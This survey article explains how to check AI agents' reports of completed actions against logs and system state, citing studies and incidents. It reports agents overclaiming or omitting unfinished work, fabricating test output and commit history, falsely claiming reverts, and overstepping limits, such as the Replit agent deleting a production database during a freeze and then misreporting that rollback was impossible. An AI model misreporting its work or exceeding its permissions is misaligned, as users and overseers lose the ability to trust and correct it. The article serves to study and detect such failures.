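# Checking AI agents' claims of completed actions against logs and ground truth

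## What an agent reports and what the report can be checked against

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over several steps to run commands, edit files, query databases and send messages. When it stops, it writes the user a short report of what it did and what resulted, for example that it saved the file, that the tests pass or that it sent the email. Sometimes the reported action failed, stopped halfway or never took place. A false completion claim states that the work is done when the records, or the actual state of the system, show otherwise.

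Checking a report means comparing it with something the model did not write, such as a log or the ground truth. A log is a record of events that the surrounding software or an outside service keeps. The ground truth is the file, database or mailbox itself. Checking matters because people increasingly read the report instead of the work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, point out that developers rarely follow an agent's individual actions, and that agents resuming a long job depend on notes from earlier sessions. An error in the report can therefore pass unchecked into the next piece of work.

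### One run, step by step

Take a user who types "Email the March invoice to Dana." A language model produces text and cannot send anything, so developers wrap it in ordinary software, the harness, which acts on some of that text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, is blunt about the division of labour: the model "never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* breaks the exchange into five steps. For the invoice they go like this:

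1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with descriptions of the available tools. One of them is a `send_email` function that takes an address, a message and an attachment.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request that names `send_email` and fills in Dana's address, the text and the invoice file.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the function.
4. The harness adds the function's output, perhaps `{"status": "sent"}`, to the conversation and passes it back to the model.
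5. The model either makes another tool call or writes to the user: "I've emailed the March invoice to Dana."

The transcript records these steps in order. The same model generates the text in steps 2 and 5 by the same process, but a program acts on the text from step 2, while a person reads the text from step 5.

The basic design doesn't require an agent's final report to match its tool calls. In Anthropic's description, the harness repeats the loop as long as the model's replies ask for a tool, and exits when a reply ends for any other reason. This exit condition doesn't compare the closing sentence with the earlier calls. If the model had skipped step 2 and written the same sentence straight away, the loop would have ended normally and the user would have read the same message. The model's input includes the tool results when it writes the report, which makes an accurate report easy to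 produce but doesn't guarantee one.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes a run as leaving three records: the plan the agent states, the log of calls it makes, and the report. The agent composes the plan and the report, but the harness writes the log as the calls happen, so the plan and the report can both be checked against a record the agent didn't write. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) makes the same split in its notation, where a run is a sequence of steps $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_T)$. Each step before the last is a triple $(r_t, a_t, o_t)$ of reasoning text, action and observation, and in the last step the final report $R$ replaces the observation. The model generates every $r_t$, every $a_t$ and $R$, so only the observations $o_t$ come from outside it.

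### How far the evidence reaches

There are five things a checker might have in hand for the invoice, each stronger than the one before.

The weakest is the report. It proves that the model generated the sentence.

The next piece of evidence is a send call in the transcript. It shows that the model asked for the email to be sent, and the checker can inspect its contents for a wrong address or a missing attachment. The checker needs other evidence to tell whether the harness carried out the request and whether the attempt worked.

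The call may also have returned success, but the tool's developer decides what counts as success. OpenAI's guide contains a sample `send_email` function that prints its inputs to the screen and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. The guide's instructions are to replace it with a real service, but a model connected to the sample could not tell from the result that no email was sent. Real services can also return success before a message is delivered. In Microsoft's Graph interface, which lets programs send mail through Outlook, the call returns the code "202 Accepted" once the system has saved the message to the sender's Drafts folder. A transport service then moves the original to Sent Items, applies the organisation's policies (which may reject the message for its content) and only then routes it onward. A copy in Sent Items is therefore no proof of delivery, since the system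 files it there before the policy check. Microsoft's reference page for the send command also warns that the 202 code does not mean processing has finished.

Acceptance by the receiving mail server is stronger evidence still. Under *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the protocol mail servers use with one another, a server that answers "250 OK" to a message takes responsibility for delivering or relaying it. If delivery then fails, the server should send back a failure notice. But Klensin acknowledges that in practice servers may drop suspected junk or hostile mail without telling the sender, so the lack of a bounce message is only weak evidence that the message was delivered.

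The last place to check is the recipient's mailbox. If Dana or her administrator finds the invoice there, it was delivered. A delivery notice is the usual substitute, but it is weaker evidence. Moore and Vaudreuil (2003), in *Delivery Status Notifications*, define "delivered" as arrival at the address the sender specified, which may be a mailing list, and state that it does not mean anyone has read the message. They also warn that notices are as easy to forge as ordinary email, and that even a "failed" notice does not guarantee non-receipt. If a connection drops at the wrong moment, the sending server transmits the message twice, and one copy can arrive while the other fails and triggers the notice.

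How much evidence a claim needs depends on what it asserts. "I called the send function" can be checked against the transcript alone. Checking "Dana has the invoice" requires looking in Dana's mailbox, and an agent that writes its report a second after receiving a 202 code cannot yet have confirmed delivery. "I've emailed Dana" could be read either way, so a checker has to decide what it means before deciding whether it is true.

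The same ladder applies to other kinds of work:

| Evidence | "I saved the file" | "The tests pass" |
|---|---|---|
| A call in the transcript | The agent asked to write to that path | The agent started the test program |
| A success result | The tool returned no error | The output lists passes and no failures |
| The state of the system | The file is at that path with the intended contents | The same tests pass on the final version of the code |
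| The purpose of the request | The program that needs the file reads this copy | The software works under real conditions |

The second and third rows differ when an agent keeps editing after its last check. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both development cases. An earlier version may well have worked, but the delivered file differed from every version in the agent's recorded runs.

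A test can also pass on the right code without showing that the agent's claim is true. One agent studied by Yang and colleagues rebuilt a plugin and ran a startup test, which passed in 19 milliseconds against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program the plugin had to work with. The agent told the user the plugin should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it immediately afterward.

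### Four terms for a misleading report

Researchers define bad reports differently, and their terms are not interchangeable. Suppose the user now asks the agent to read all twelve invoices in a folder and email Dana the total.

A false success is a run that fails its programmatic check although the agent declares it a success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) describes an airline agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card when the database holds no such refund. Identifying a false success means comparing the agent's closing claim with the system's end state. If the agent admits that it could not do the task, Advani classes the run as an honest failure, and if the closing message fits neither pattern, as ambiguous. A run that passes its check cannot be a false success, even if the agent misreports how it completed the task.

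*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a report of work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. The paper uses this test because it requires no judgement about intent and does not depend on whether the result is right. If an agent opened nine of twelve invoices and wrote "I read all twelve," that is an overclaim even if the other three were blank and the total is correct. The paper distinguishes overclaiming from hallucination, which is usually judged against the source text or facts about the world. An overclaim conflicts with tool records already in the model's input.

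An omission leaves the same gap without a false sentence, as when the agent writes "I've emailed Dana the total" and doesn't mention the three unread invoices. Smyth and colleagues count both overclaims and omissions as misleading, and call a report that discloses the gap an "admission". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich instead use "omission" for the share of logged actions that the report does not refer to. By that measure, almost any readable summary omits a great deal, and most of those omissions are harmless, but leaving out the three invoices matters because the user asked for all twelve.

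Yang and colleagues study unfaithful claims, which are claims an agent makes about its own work that its records contradict or do not support. This category is broader than overclaiming because it includes wrong counts, results credited to the wrong file, and causes the agent never established. One agent report in their study gave the number of pending to-do items as 14 when the folder held ten. The agent had created the new items, so only the count was wrong. Checking individual claims won't reveal omissions, because an omission contains no claim to look up. Finding one requires comparing the user's request with the log and looking for what the report leaves out.

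### The two-variable definition

Xu and colleagues, who built a system that monitors a model's internal activity for false reports, reduce the matter to two yes-or-no judgements. Let $x$ be the user's instruction. The first judgement, $\phi_{\text{exec}}(x, \tau)$, is 1 if the run supports the conclusion that the agent completed $x$ as required, and 0 otherwise. The second, $\phi_{\text{report}}(x, R)$, is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed $x$, and 0 otherwise. A report is unfaithful when

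$$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x, \tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x, R).$$

With two values, the inequality holds only when the report amounts to "completed" (1) and the execution supports only "not completed" (0). When the two judgements agree, the report is faithful, even if both are 0 and the agent admits a failure. A report is also faithful if the agent could not open the required file, used a web search instead, and clearly disclosed the switch. Xu and colleagues treat the inequality as a mismatch between two records, not as evidence of intent to deceive.

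The reverse inequality, $\phi_{\text{exec}} > \phi_{\text{report}}$, is under-reporting. For example, the invoice reached Dana, but the agent reports that it couldn't send it, so the user sends it again and Dana gets two. Xu and colleagues leave this error out of their study. It becomes important when people try to reduce false reports, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming nothing. For this reason, Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluations include over-hedged reports. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but it had missed one, a chart button. A good correction flags the button and keeps the other six places, whereas withdrawing the whole claim would also remove true information.

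The two binary variables judge the task as a whole, so they don't naturally fit a report with one false detail among ten true ones. Also, $\phi_{\text{exec}} = 0$ covers both runs that show the agent failed and runs that merely don't show it succeeded. This ambiguity matters little for Xu and colleagues, because their failure cases used restricted environments in which the agent could not complete the task as asked. Outside an experiment, failure isn't guaranteed in this way, so a checker needs a way to record uncertainty.

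### Three verdicts

A checker can give each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the records or the ground truth establish it for the scope and version the agent asserted, and contradicted if they conflict with it. If they do neither, the verdict is "cannot be determined".

*ATOBench* (2026) uses the same division, with "unverifiable" as the third label, to grade reports by agents that probe computer systems for security holes. Graders may mark a claim contradicted only when there is a decisive conflict. They may treat the report as evidence of what the agent claimed, but not of what happened. The same rule applies to an agent's later admissions. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. They left 56 of these unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

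Some schemes use only two verdicts. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which presents a method for judging agents' behaviour against a list of criteria, uses "unmet" both for a criterion with evidence against it and for one still undecided when the checking budget runs out. This is reasonable for awarding credit, where the agent can be required to prove that it met the criterion, but it is a poor basis for calling a report false.

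A claim can also be unfaithful when the verdict on its truth is "cannot be determined." In one case collected by Yang and colleagues, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors, and filtered the output down to the line that listed 236 files checked and no fixes applied. The agent reported "All clean." The claim was unfaithful because the line showed only that the check had run, not whether it had found anything. Later validation turned up a formatting error.

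Missing records need the most care, because the lack of a log entry shows that a reported action didn't happen only if the log would have recorded it. Agents often delegate to subagents, and some harnesses store subagents' calls in separate files. Smyth and colleagues had to gather those files before they could measure which documents an agent had read. Other actions are side effects of a command and aren't named in the command itself. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that `npm install` had generated `package-lock.json`, but no entry in the transcript confirmed that the file existed afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because the file had been absent before, the installation succeeded in that folder, and the command normally creates the file, whereas the team's automated detector flagged the claim as unfaithful.

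If a log captures every event of a given type, by every route, from the start of the run to the end, then the absence of an entry shows that no such event occurred. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026), a paper on consistency in multi-agent systems, builds this condition into the record. Its worked example marks the trace as fully observed up to a normal final checkpoint, and the accompanying metadata permits a search for negative evidence. Checking an agent's claim that it did not do something also depends on the log being complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count "I did not modify the config" as supported when no log entry touches the named file, but this check would miss a script that rewrote the file without naming it.

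A transcript with no send call contradicts the agent's report that it emailed the invoice if `send_email` is the only way to send mail from the machine and the harness logs every use of it. If the agent also had a command line, it could have sent the invoice from there, so the checker has to go through the commands it ran before calling the report false.

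## The kinds of false report, with documented cases

Most of the false reports that researchers have documented in detail describe work the agent did but overstate its results. The best evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who sorted 339 unfaithful claims by what was wrong with them. The claims come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They are the 395 admitted errors mentioned earlier, minus the unresolved ones. Two of the authors coded the claims independently, and their agreement averaged 0.757 across the eleven subtypes on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

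### A taxonomy of 339 admitted claims

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with the number of claims in each |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | A required part is missing (110); the promised behaviour fails under some condition (71); an intermediate result stands in for proof that the whole thing works (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong outcome of a check (21); wrong history of actions (13); wrong number (11) |
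| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A cause the agent never established (25); a false rule about how a tool behaves (17) |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Credited to the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) |

A claim can carry several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

The most common problem is that an agent reports a task as finished when parts of it are missing. In one case, the user wanted a dropdown menu for choosing a domain on a web page. The agent updated a form and the server code behind it, the project built without errors, and the agent reported "All changes are in place." But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries inline were still plain text boxes. The build could not have revealed this, because the old controls were still valid code. A checker has to work out which places the request covers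 and look at each of them.

Failures under a particular condition are harder to spot, because the edit can be exactly as the agent described it. One agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious security findings. But the page set its own limit of 100 on every search, so the new default never applied. Reading the edited file would only have confirmed the change. Finding the error required tracing a search from the page to the service, or counting the results.

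In the third subtype of overstated success, the agent completes a step and infers the outcome. A user reported errors about missing database tables, and the agent added calls to a routine that was meant to create them. "This ensures tables exist," it wrote. The routine split its instructions into chunks and discarded any that began with a comment. Every chunk did, so it discarded them all. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. Listing the tables in the database would have shown whether they existed, without a restart.

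Misattributed evidence is real but belongs to something else. One agent pushed a fix and told the user it was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge one line of work into another). That pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. Comparing the timestamps of the merge and the fix was enough to disprove the claim.

Faulty explanations are the hardest to check against a log, because a log records events and not their causes. An agent investigating silent audio playback blamed a browser function that it said produced a stream with no sound. A subagent had suggested this only as a possibility, and neither the agent's observations nor later diagnostics singled out that function. Such claims matter less to someone who only wants to know whether the agent did the work, but they can misdirect the next repair.

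### Four claims and the records that exposed them

An agent updating a contributor's pull request merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done." But the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (their own copy of the repository), and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The tests ran on the agent's local copy, so the passing results didn't show where the work had been pushed. The claim can be checked against the pull request, which lists the latest commit (saved version) it contains. That commit was not the one the agent had made. The user noticed the problem because the pull request still showed conflicts.

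After pushing a fix to a live service, another agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy." The agent relied on a genuine deployment result that showed a healthy service, but the result named an older commit. The server was still running the old process and hadn't started the new build. Comparing the commit in the result with the one the agent had just pushed would have exposed the error.

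**"All clean."** In the Biome case from the previous section, the command in the transcript included a filter that discarded every line without the word "Checked". Yang and colleagues found that Biome can print the same summary line alongside error messages, so the filtered output can look clean even when there are errors. A checker who also reads the command will see the filter and know to run the command again without it.

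**A plugin that "should start normally."** The mock-client test described earlier never touched the services of OpenCode, the program the plugin was for. The test's setup alone shows that the agent's claim was unsupported. Only a launch in OpenCode could show that it was false, and the user's next attempt did. The word "should" left some room for doubt, but the agent also assured the user that startup wouldn't hang. Yang and colleagues suggest that an accurate agent would have reported that the mock test passed in 19 milliseconds and that startup in OpenCode was still unchecked.

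### Few of the admitted errors were invented actions

Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when an action occurred, or what it changed. At least one of these described work the agent had partly done. In the tooltip report from the previous section, the agent had written the shared tooltip and imported it into the chart button's file, but had never added it to the button.

A checker that only looks for a logged call matching each reported action would pass the merge, the tests, the push, the linter run and the startup test, because all of them happened. To catch the false reports, it would also have to check what each action established: which branch received the push, which version the health result applied to and which program the startup test started.

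The 3.8% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents invent actions in general, because the study included only errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users notice that a plugin hangs as soon as they launch it, but they may never see any sign that an agent falsely claimed to have read a file. Invented actions could therefore be more common among unchallenged errors. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may have altered the category frequencies, and that leaving out claims with incomplete records favours well-documented problems. The conversations also come from early adopters, developers who opted into logging on public repositories. The percentages in the table are shares of admitted errors, whereas the 37.24% figure is the share of randomly sampled reports in which the team found at least one unfaithful claim.

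### False reports in public bug trackers

Bug trackers capture different cases, since people tend to file an issue when the damage is serious. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI coding systems and confirmed 547 safety failures that arose in ordinary use. They labeled 86 of these (15.7%) "deception", meaning that the agent made an unsupported claim to have done or investigated something. They labeled 53 (9.7%) "fabrication", where the agent also produced false evidence such as a made-up test log, and 50 (9.1%) "false assurance", where it confidently presented flawed or unverified work as sound. The labels can overlap, and they describe the agent's output, not its intent.

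Fabrication corrupts the evidence a reader would normally use to check a report. In one incident, an agent rewrote working code against instructions, and when the new code crashed, the agent explained the crash by citing a commit history that didn't exist. An agent can also fabricate test output or history that it pastes into a report, so the checker has to fetch the original from the test runner or the repository.

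In another incident, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code to a live web service without modifying anything already there. According to the user's bug report, the agent changed a configuration file anyway, then said that it had reverted the change and that `git diff`, a command that lists differences between versions of files, showed no changes. The user found that the changes were still there. Someone who checks such a claim by running plain `git diff` will also see no changes if the agent has committed its edits, so it is safer to compare the files with the last version from before the session.

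The collection contains only failures, so these counts can't be turned into rates. Al Hasan and Biswas also warn that a few popular tools, such as Claude Code, account for much of it. The 15.7% is a share of all safety failures, including deleted files and leaked passwords, and "deception" is a broader label than a misstated action, so the figure isn't comparable with the 3.8% above. Most of the underlying accounts come from users and rarely include a transcript, so outsiders have little to check them against.

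### When researchers can inspect the machine

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to email, chat, files and a command line. Because the researchers controlled the machines and accounts, they could compare what an agent reported with what was actually there.

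In one case, a researcher who was not the owner of an agent named Ash emailed it a fictional password and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its own email setup and claimed that the password was gone. The owner logged into the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there. The reset had removed only Ash's local access, and it left the owner without a working email setup. Looking for the message on Ash's own machine would have seemed to confirm the deletion.

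A similar problem arose when another researcher demanded that Ash erase the names of lab members from its memory. Ash removed them from its files and said "the record is gone," but the claim was false because the names were still in the conversation it was processing. A second researcher caught the inconsistency when Ash acknowledged in a private chat that it knew the person who had complained.

Ash also gave a report that misled mainly by omission. A user asked the agent to write timestamps to a file and monitor it. The agent launched two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" The scripts were running, but the user had asked for a short check and now had two permanent processes on the owner's server. A list of running processes would have revealed them.

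Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures occur under realistic conditions, which requires only one example. They did not estimate how often this happens, and their participants were trying to provoke failures.

Agents can also deny actions that took place. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file could run in place of a software module with the same name. In the 62 trials that triggered the planted code, agents mentioned the security issue in only 13 final reports, and in three of those they denied that the code had run. Independent logs showed that it had run 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials.

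Inspecting the workspace afterwards wasn't reliable either. The planted code left a marker file, which GPT-5.6 Luna deleted in one trial and overwrote with a summary of its task in another. Only the history of changes to the file system showed what had happened. The current state is the best evidence for a claim about what a system contains now, but checking a claim about what happened earlier may require a log, because later work can remove the traces.

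### The Replit database

In the best-known public case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out Replit's coding agent, posted that it had deleted a live database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable.

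The false report came after the unauthorised deletion, when the agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database and that it had destroyed every version. According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), he tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollback as covering database changes, so there was reason to doubt the agent's claim even before Lemkin tested it.

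Unlike most errors in the taxonomy, this one made the outcome look worse than it was. The agent said the damage was permanent when it wasn't, and a user who believed it might have given up on recoverable data. It had also confessed to Lemkin that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds." A confession is no more reliable than any other report, though this one would have sounded quite credible to someone who had just lost a database.

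Lemkin also accused the agent of covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and of lying about a unit test (a small automated test of one piece of code). The public evidence for these accusations is much weaker because it consists of his own posts and screenshots, whereas Masad's statement supports his account of the deletion.

### Edits that never reached the disk

The software around the model can also cause a false report. *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user's post on Google's developer forum, describes a session with Antigravity, Google's coding tool, running the model Gemini 3 Flash. The tool displayed changes to seven files, two of them new, and the user clicked "Accept all." The agent then reported that it had implemented and verified the feature, and included test output in which every test passed.

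The user searched the whole disk for the two new files and found neither. The repository's status listed no new files, and its reflog, a local record of where its branches have pointed, contained no sign that anyone had committed the work and then undone it. The post concludes that none of the seven changes existed, but it isn't entirely consistent, because it also quotes the agent as saying that the user had confirmed an uncommitted edit in one of the seven files. The missing test file is still enough to discredit the test output.

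The cause is less clear. When the user confronted it, the agent said that its editing tools hold changes in a temporary buffer, return messages such as "Created file", and write to disk only when the user accepts. If that is right, the model was working from misleading tool results, and the failure to write the files after the click was a fault in Antigravity. The test output is harder to explain, because the agent said it had made the output up but also said it could not tell why its commands had appeared to succeed on files that didn't exist. Either the model wrote the output itself or the command tool returned something false. A harness log of the commands and their raw results would show which happened. The agent's explanation can't settle the question, because the same model generated it afterward, having seen the user's evidence.

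In a preliminary analysis of 15 incidents from their own collection, Al Hasan and Biswas traced nine to the model and six to the surrounding software. The sample is too small to give a reliable split, but it suggests that investigators shouldn't assume every false report originates in the model.

### The cost of putting a report right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of their cases from the disputed report to the last activity that dealt with it:

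| Per case | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further user turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Agent tool calls | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The median time is less than half the mean, so a typical case was fairly quick and a minority took far longer. "Recorded time" covers the periods when the model was responding or a tool was running. It excludes the gaps before the user's next message, when people did most of their reading, testing and working out what had gone wrong.

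In the "Done" case, the user pointed out that the pull request still had conflicts, and the agent pushed again, this time to a branch with the expected name. The pull request didn't change. The agent then discovered that it had been pushing to the wrong repository. It connected to the contributor's fork, pushed the commit there and confirmed that the pull request now contained it. The agent would have had to do much of this work even if it had reported the failed delivery accurately, so the totals overstate the effort caused by the false statement alone.

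Errors can also spread into a project's records. The agent that miscounted the to-do items had written the wrong total into a status file, so it had to correct the file as well as what it had said in the conversation. It delivered the correction in a pull request, which the user then downloaded.

Yang and colleagues also labelled 40.28% of the user messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% of messages from other sessions. They didn't match the two groups by task, so some of the dissatisfaction may be with software that still didn't work rather than with the false report. The study also measures only the effects of errors that users caught, because it starts counting when a user challenges the agent. It misses cases where a user accepts a false report and builds on it.

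## How often reports are wrong in controlled tests

In a controlled test, researchers choose the tasks and check how each run ended, so they can count all false reports, including those a user would miss. Published rates range from 3% to over 90%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the denominator and the type of task.

### One count, three rates

Advani studied runs from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations with an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. A program marks each run by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one. Across 9,876 runs, eight models succeeded 8,146 times and failed 1,730 times. In 616 of the failures, the agent's closing message declared success. That count gives three different rates:

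| Question | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| When an agent fails, how often does it declare success? | 616 / 1,730 | 35.6% |
| How many runs end in a false success? | 616 / 9,876 | 6.2% |
| When an agent declares success, how often has it failed? | 616 / (616 + 8,146) | 7.0% |

The 35.6% figure is useful for comparing how often models claim success after failing. An operator who wants to know how many customers will leave with a false assurance needs the 6.2% figure, which covers all runs. A customer who sees only a message saying that the refund has gone through needs the 7.0% figure, which is the share of success messages that are false. Advani classified closing messages for failed runs only, so the 7.0% figure holds only if every successful run declared success. If a fifth of the successful runs had not, the rate would be 8.6%.

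The three rates are linked. Let $f$ be the share of runs that fail, $h$ the share of failed runs that the agent declares successful, and $s$ the share of successful runs that it declares successful. Then

$$P(\text{failed} \mid \text{declared success}) = \frac{fh}{fh + (1-f)s}.$$

On tau2-bench, $f = 0.175$ and $h = 0.356$, and setting $s = 1$ gives the 7.0%. If the same agents took on harder tasks and failed half the time, but were as candid about failure as before ($h$ unchanged), 26% of their success messages would be false, nearly four times the share on tau2-bench.

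Advani's second data set comes from AppWorld, a benchmark of chores in simulated personal apps, where some agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish. In failed runs with an explicit status, the agents wrote "success" 75.8% of the time (1,425 of 1,879). The figure is dated, because the models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder. It also excludes many runs, including all those by two of the four agent designs, which never wrote "fail". The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success declarations were false. These agents failed most of their tasks, which raised that share by leaving few true successes to report.

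### Differences between domains and models

The pooled 7.0% doesn't describe any of the three tau2-bench domains. Advani's counts by domain work out roughly as follows, with the last column again assuming that every successful run declared success:

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | Share of all runs | Share of success declarations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% | 11% |
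| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% | 12% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Telecom accounts for 41% of the runs but almost none of the false successes. One possible reason is that the simulated telecom customer can check the state of the system independently, which may make it harder for the agent to finish on a false claim. In the other two domains, only the agent can change that state. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since tau2-bench has only one domain like telecom, and it produced just 15 false successes. The tasks also differ in other ways. Advani's "honest failure" label, which covers 79% of the telecom failures, includes handing the customer to a human, so a domain where agents readily hand customers over would show a high share of honest failures even if the customer checked nothing.

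Models differ almost as much. GPT-5.2 declared success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%, with Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at around 30–35%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the range is better evidence of how widely models can differ than of how any current model behaves.

### A confident closing is not always a false statement

Advani used a script to decide which failed runs had declared success. The script searches the closing message for confident phrases, such as "successfully", "all set" or simply "has been", and for signs of admitted failure, such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human. A failed run counts as a false success if the script finds only confident phrases.

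An agent might refund the wrong booking and then accurately tell the customer which one it refunded. The run counts as a false success because the database is wrong and the message is confidently worded, even though every sentence in the message is true.

Human reviewers confirmed 92 of 100 false-success labels in a validation sample. The reviewers classified how the agent closed the conversation, and Advani doesn't report a separate check of whether each claimed action took place. The 616 runs are therefore best read as failed jobs that the agent presented as finished. Comparing the messages with the logs might show that some of the claimed actions did happen.

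### Long reviews that the agent could have finished

Smyth and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by testing a narrower kind of claim, namely which files the agent had read. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, contains five jobs:

- auditing the security of a billing service (100 files)
- reviewing the configuration of a cloud system (100 files)
- deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
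- vetting a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- planning a software team's next two weeks or so of work, a "sprint", from its backlog (519 files)

In each job, the agent must write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped its review. The jobs are long but feasible. The tools work, the prompts don't pressure the agent to claim success, and each job's files fit in the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. Those eight ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each model did each job 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

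A file counts as touched if a tool result contains even one line that appears in no other file, including a line returned by a keyword search or a subagent. By this generous standard, agents touched every file in only 366 runs (32.1%). For the other 774, an AI judge compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files. It classified 409 reports (52.8%) as claiming full coverage, 213 (27.5%) as not mentioning the untouched files, and 152 (19.6%) as disclosing them. The false claims and omissions account for 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

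| Model | Incomplete runs | Claimed full coverage | Left out the gap | Admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
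| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The last three columns are shares of incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 had by far the lowest rate of explicit false claims, but it misled the reader in three-quarters of its incomplete runs, mostly by not mentioning that the work was incomplete. Claude Opus 5 admitted unfinished work more often than any other model, but it was still misleading in 59% of its incomplete runs.

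These reports can differ greatly from run to run. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. In another proof review, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you."

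The study counts a file as read if the model saw any of its lines, so it misses some overclaims. GPT-5.6 Sol saw lines from all 240 proofs and reported reading them all. Its run counts as full coverage, although it saw only 57% of the lines. In 17.8% of the runs where the model read at least part of every file, it read less than half the lines.

The AI judge is a smaller worry. Smyth and colleagues had it classify each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether a report claimed full coverage or left out the gap, so they hardly affect the 80.4% figure, which combines the two. However, the repeated verdicts all came from one model, so their consistency doesn't show that they were correct.

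### Did the unread files matter?

An agent might skip files because it can tell they are irrelevant. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each job, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off, and checked whether the brief mentioned the defects.

| Type of run | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left out the gap | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
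| Claimed full coverage falsely | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admitted the gap | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. The misses came mostly from evidence that hadn't reached the agent, not from the false claim. An agent's brief reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had reached the agent, and only 1.8% of the time otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more defects, but their readers knew that part of the material was unchecked.

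An agent that has read a file may still report inaccurately on whether it checked the contents. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and wrote that it had checked the argument line by line. A record of which files the agent opened would support that claim.

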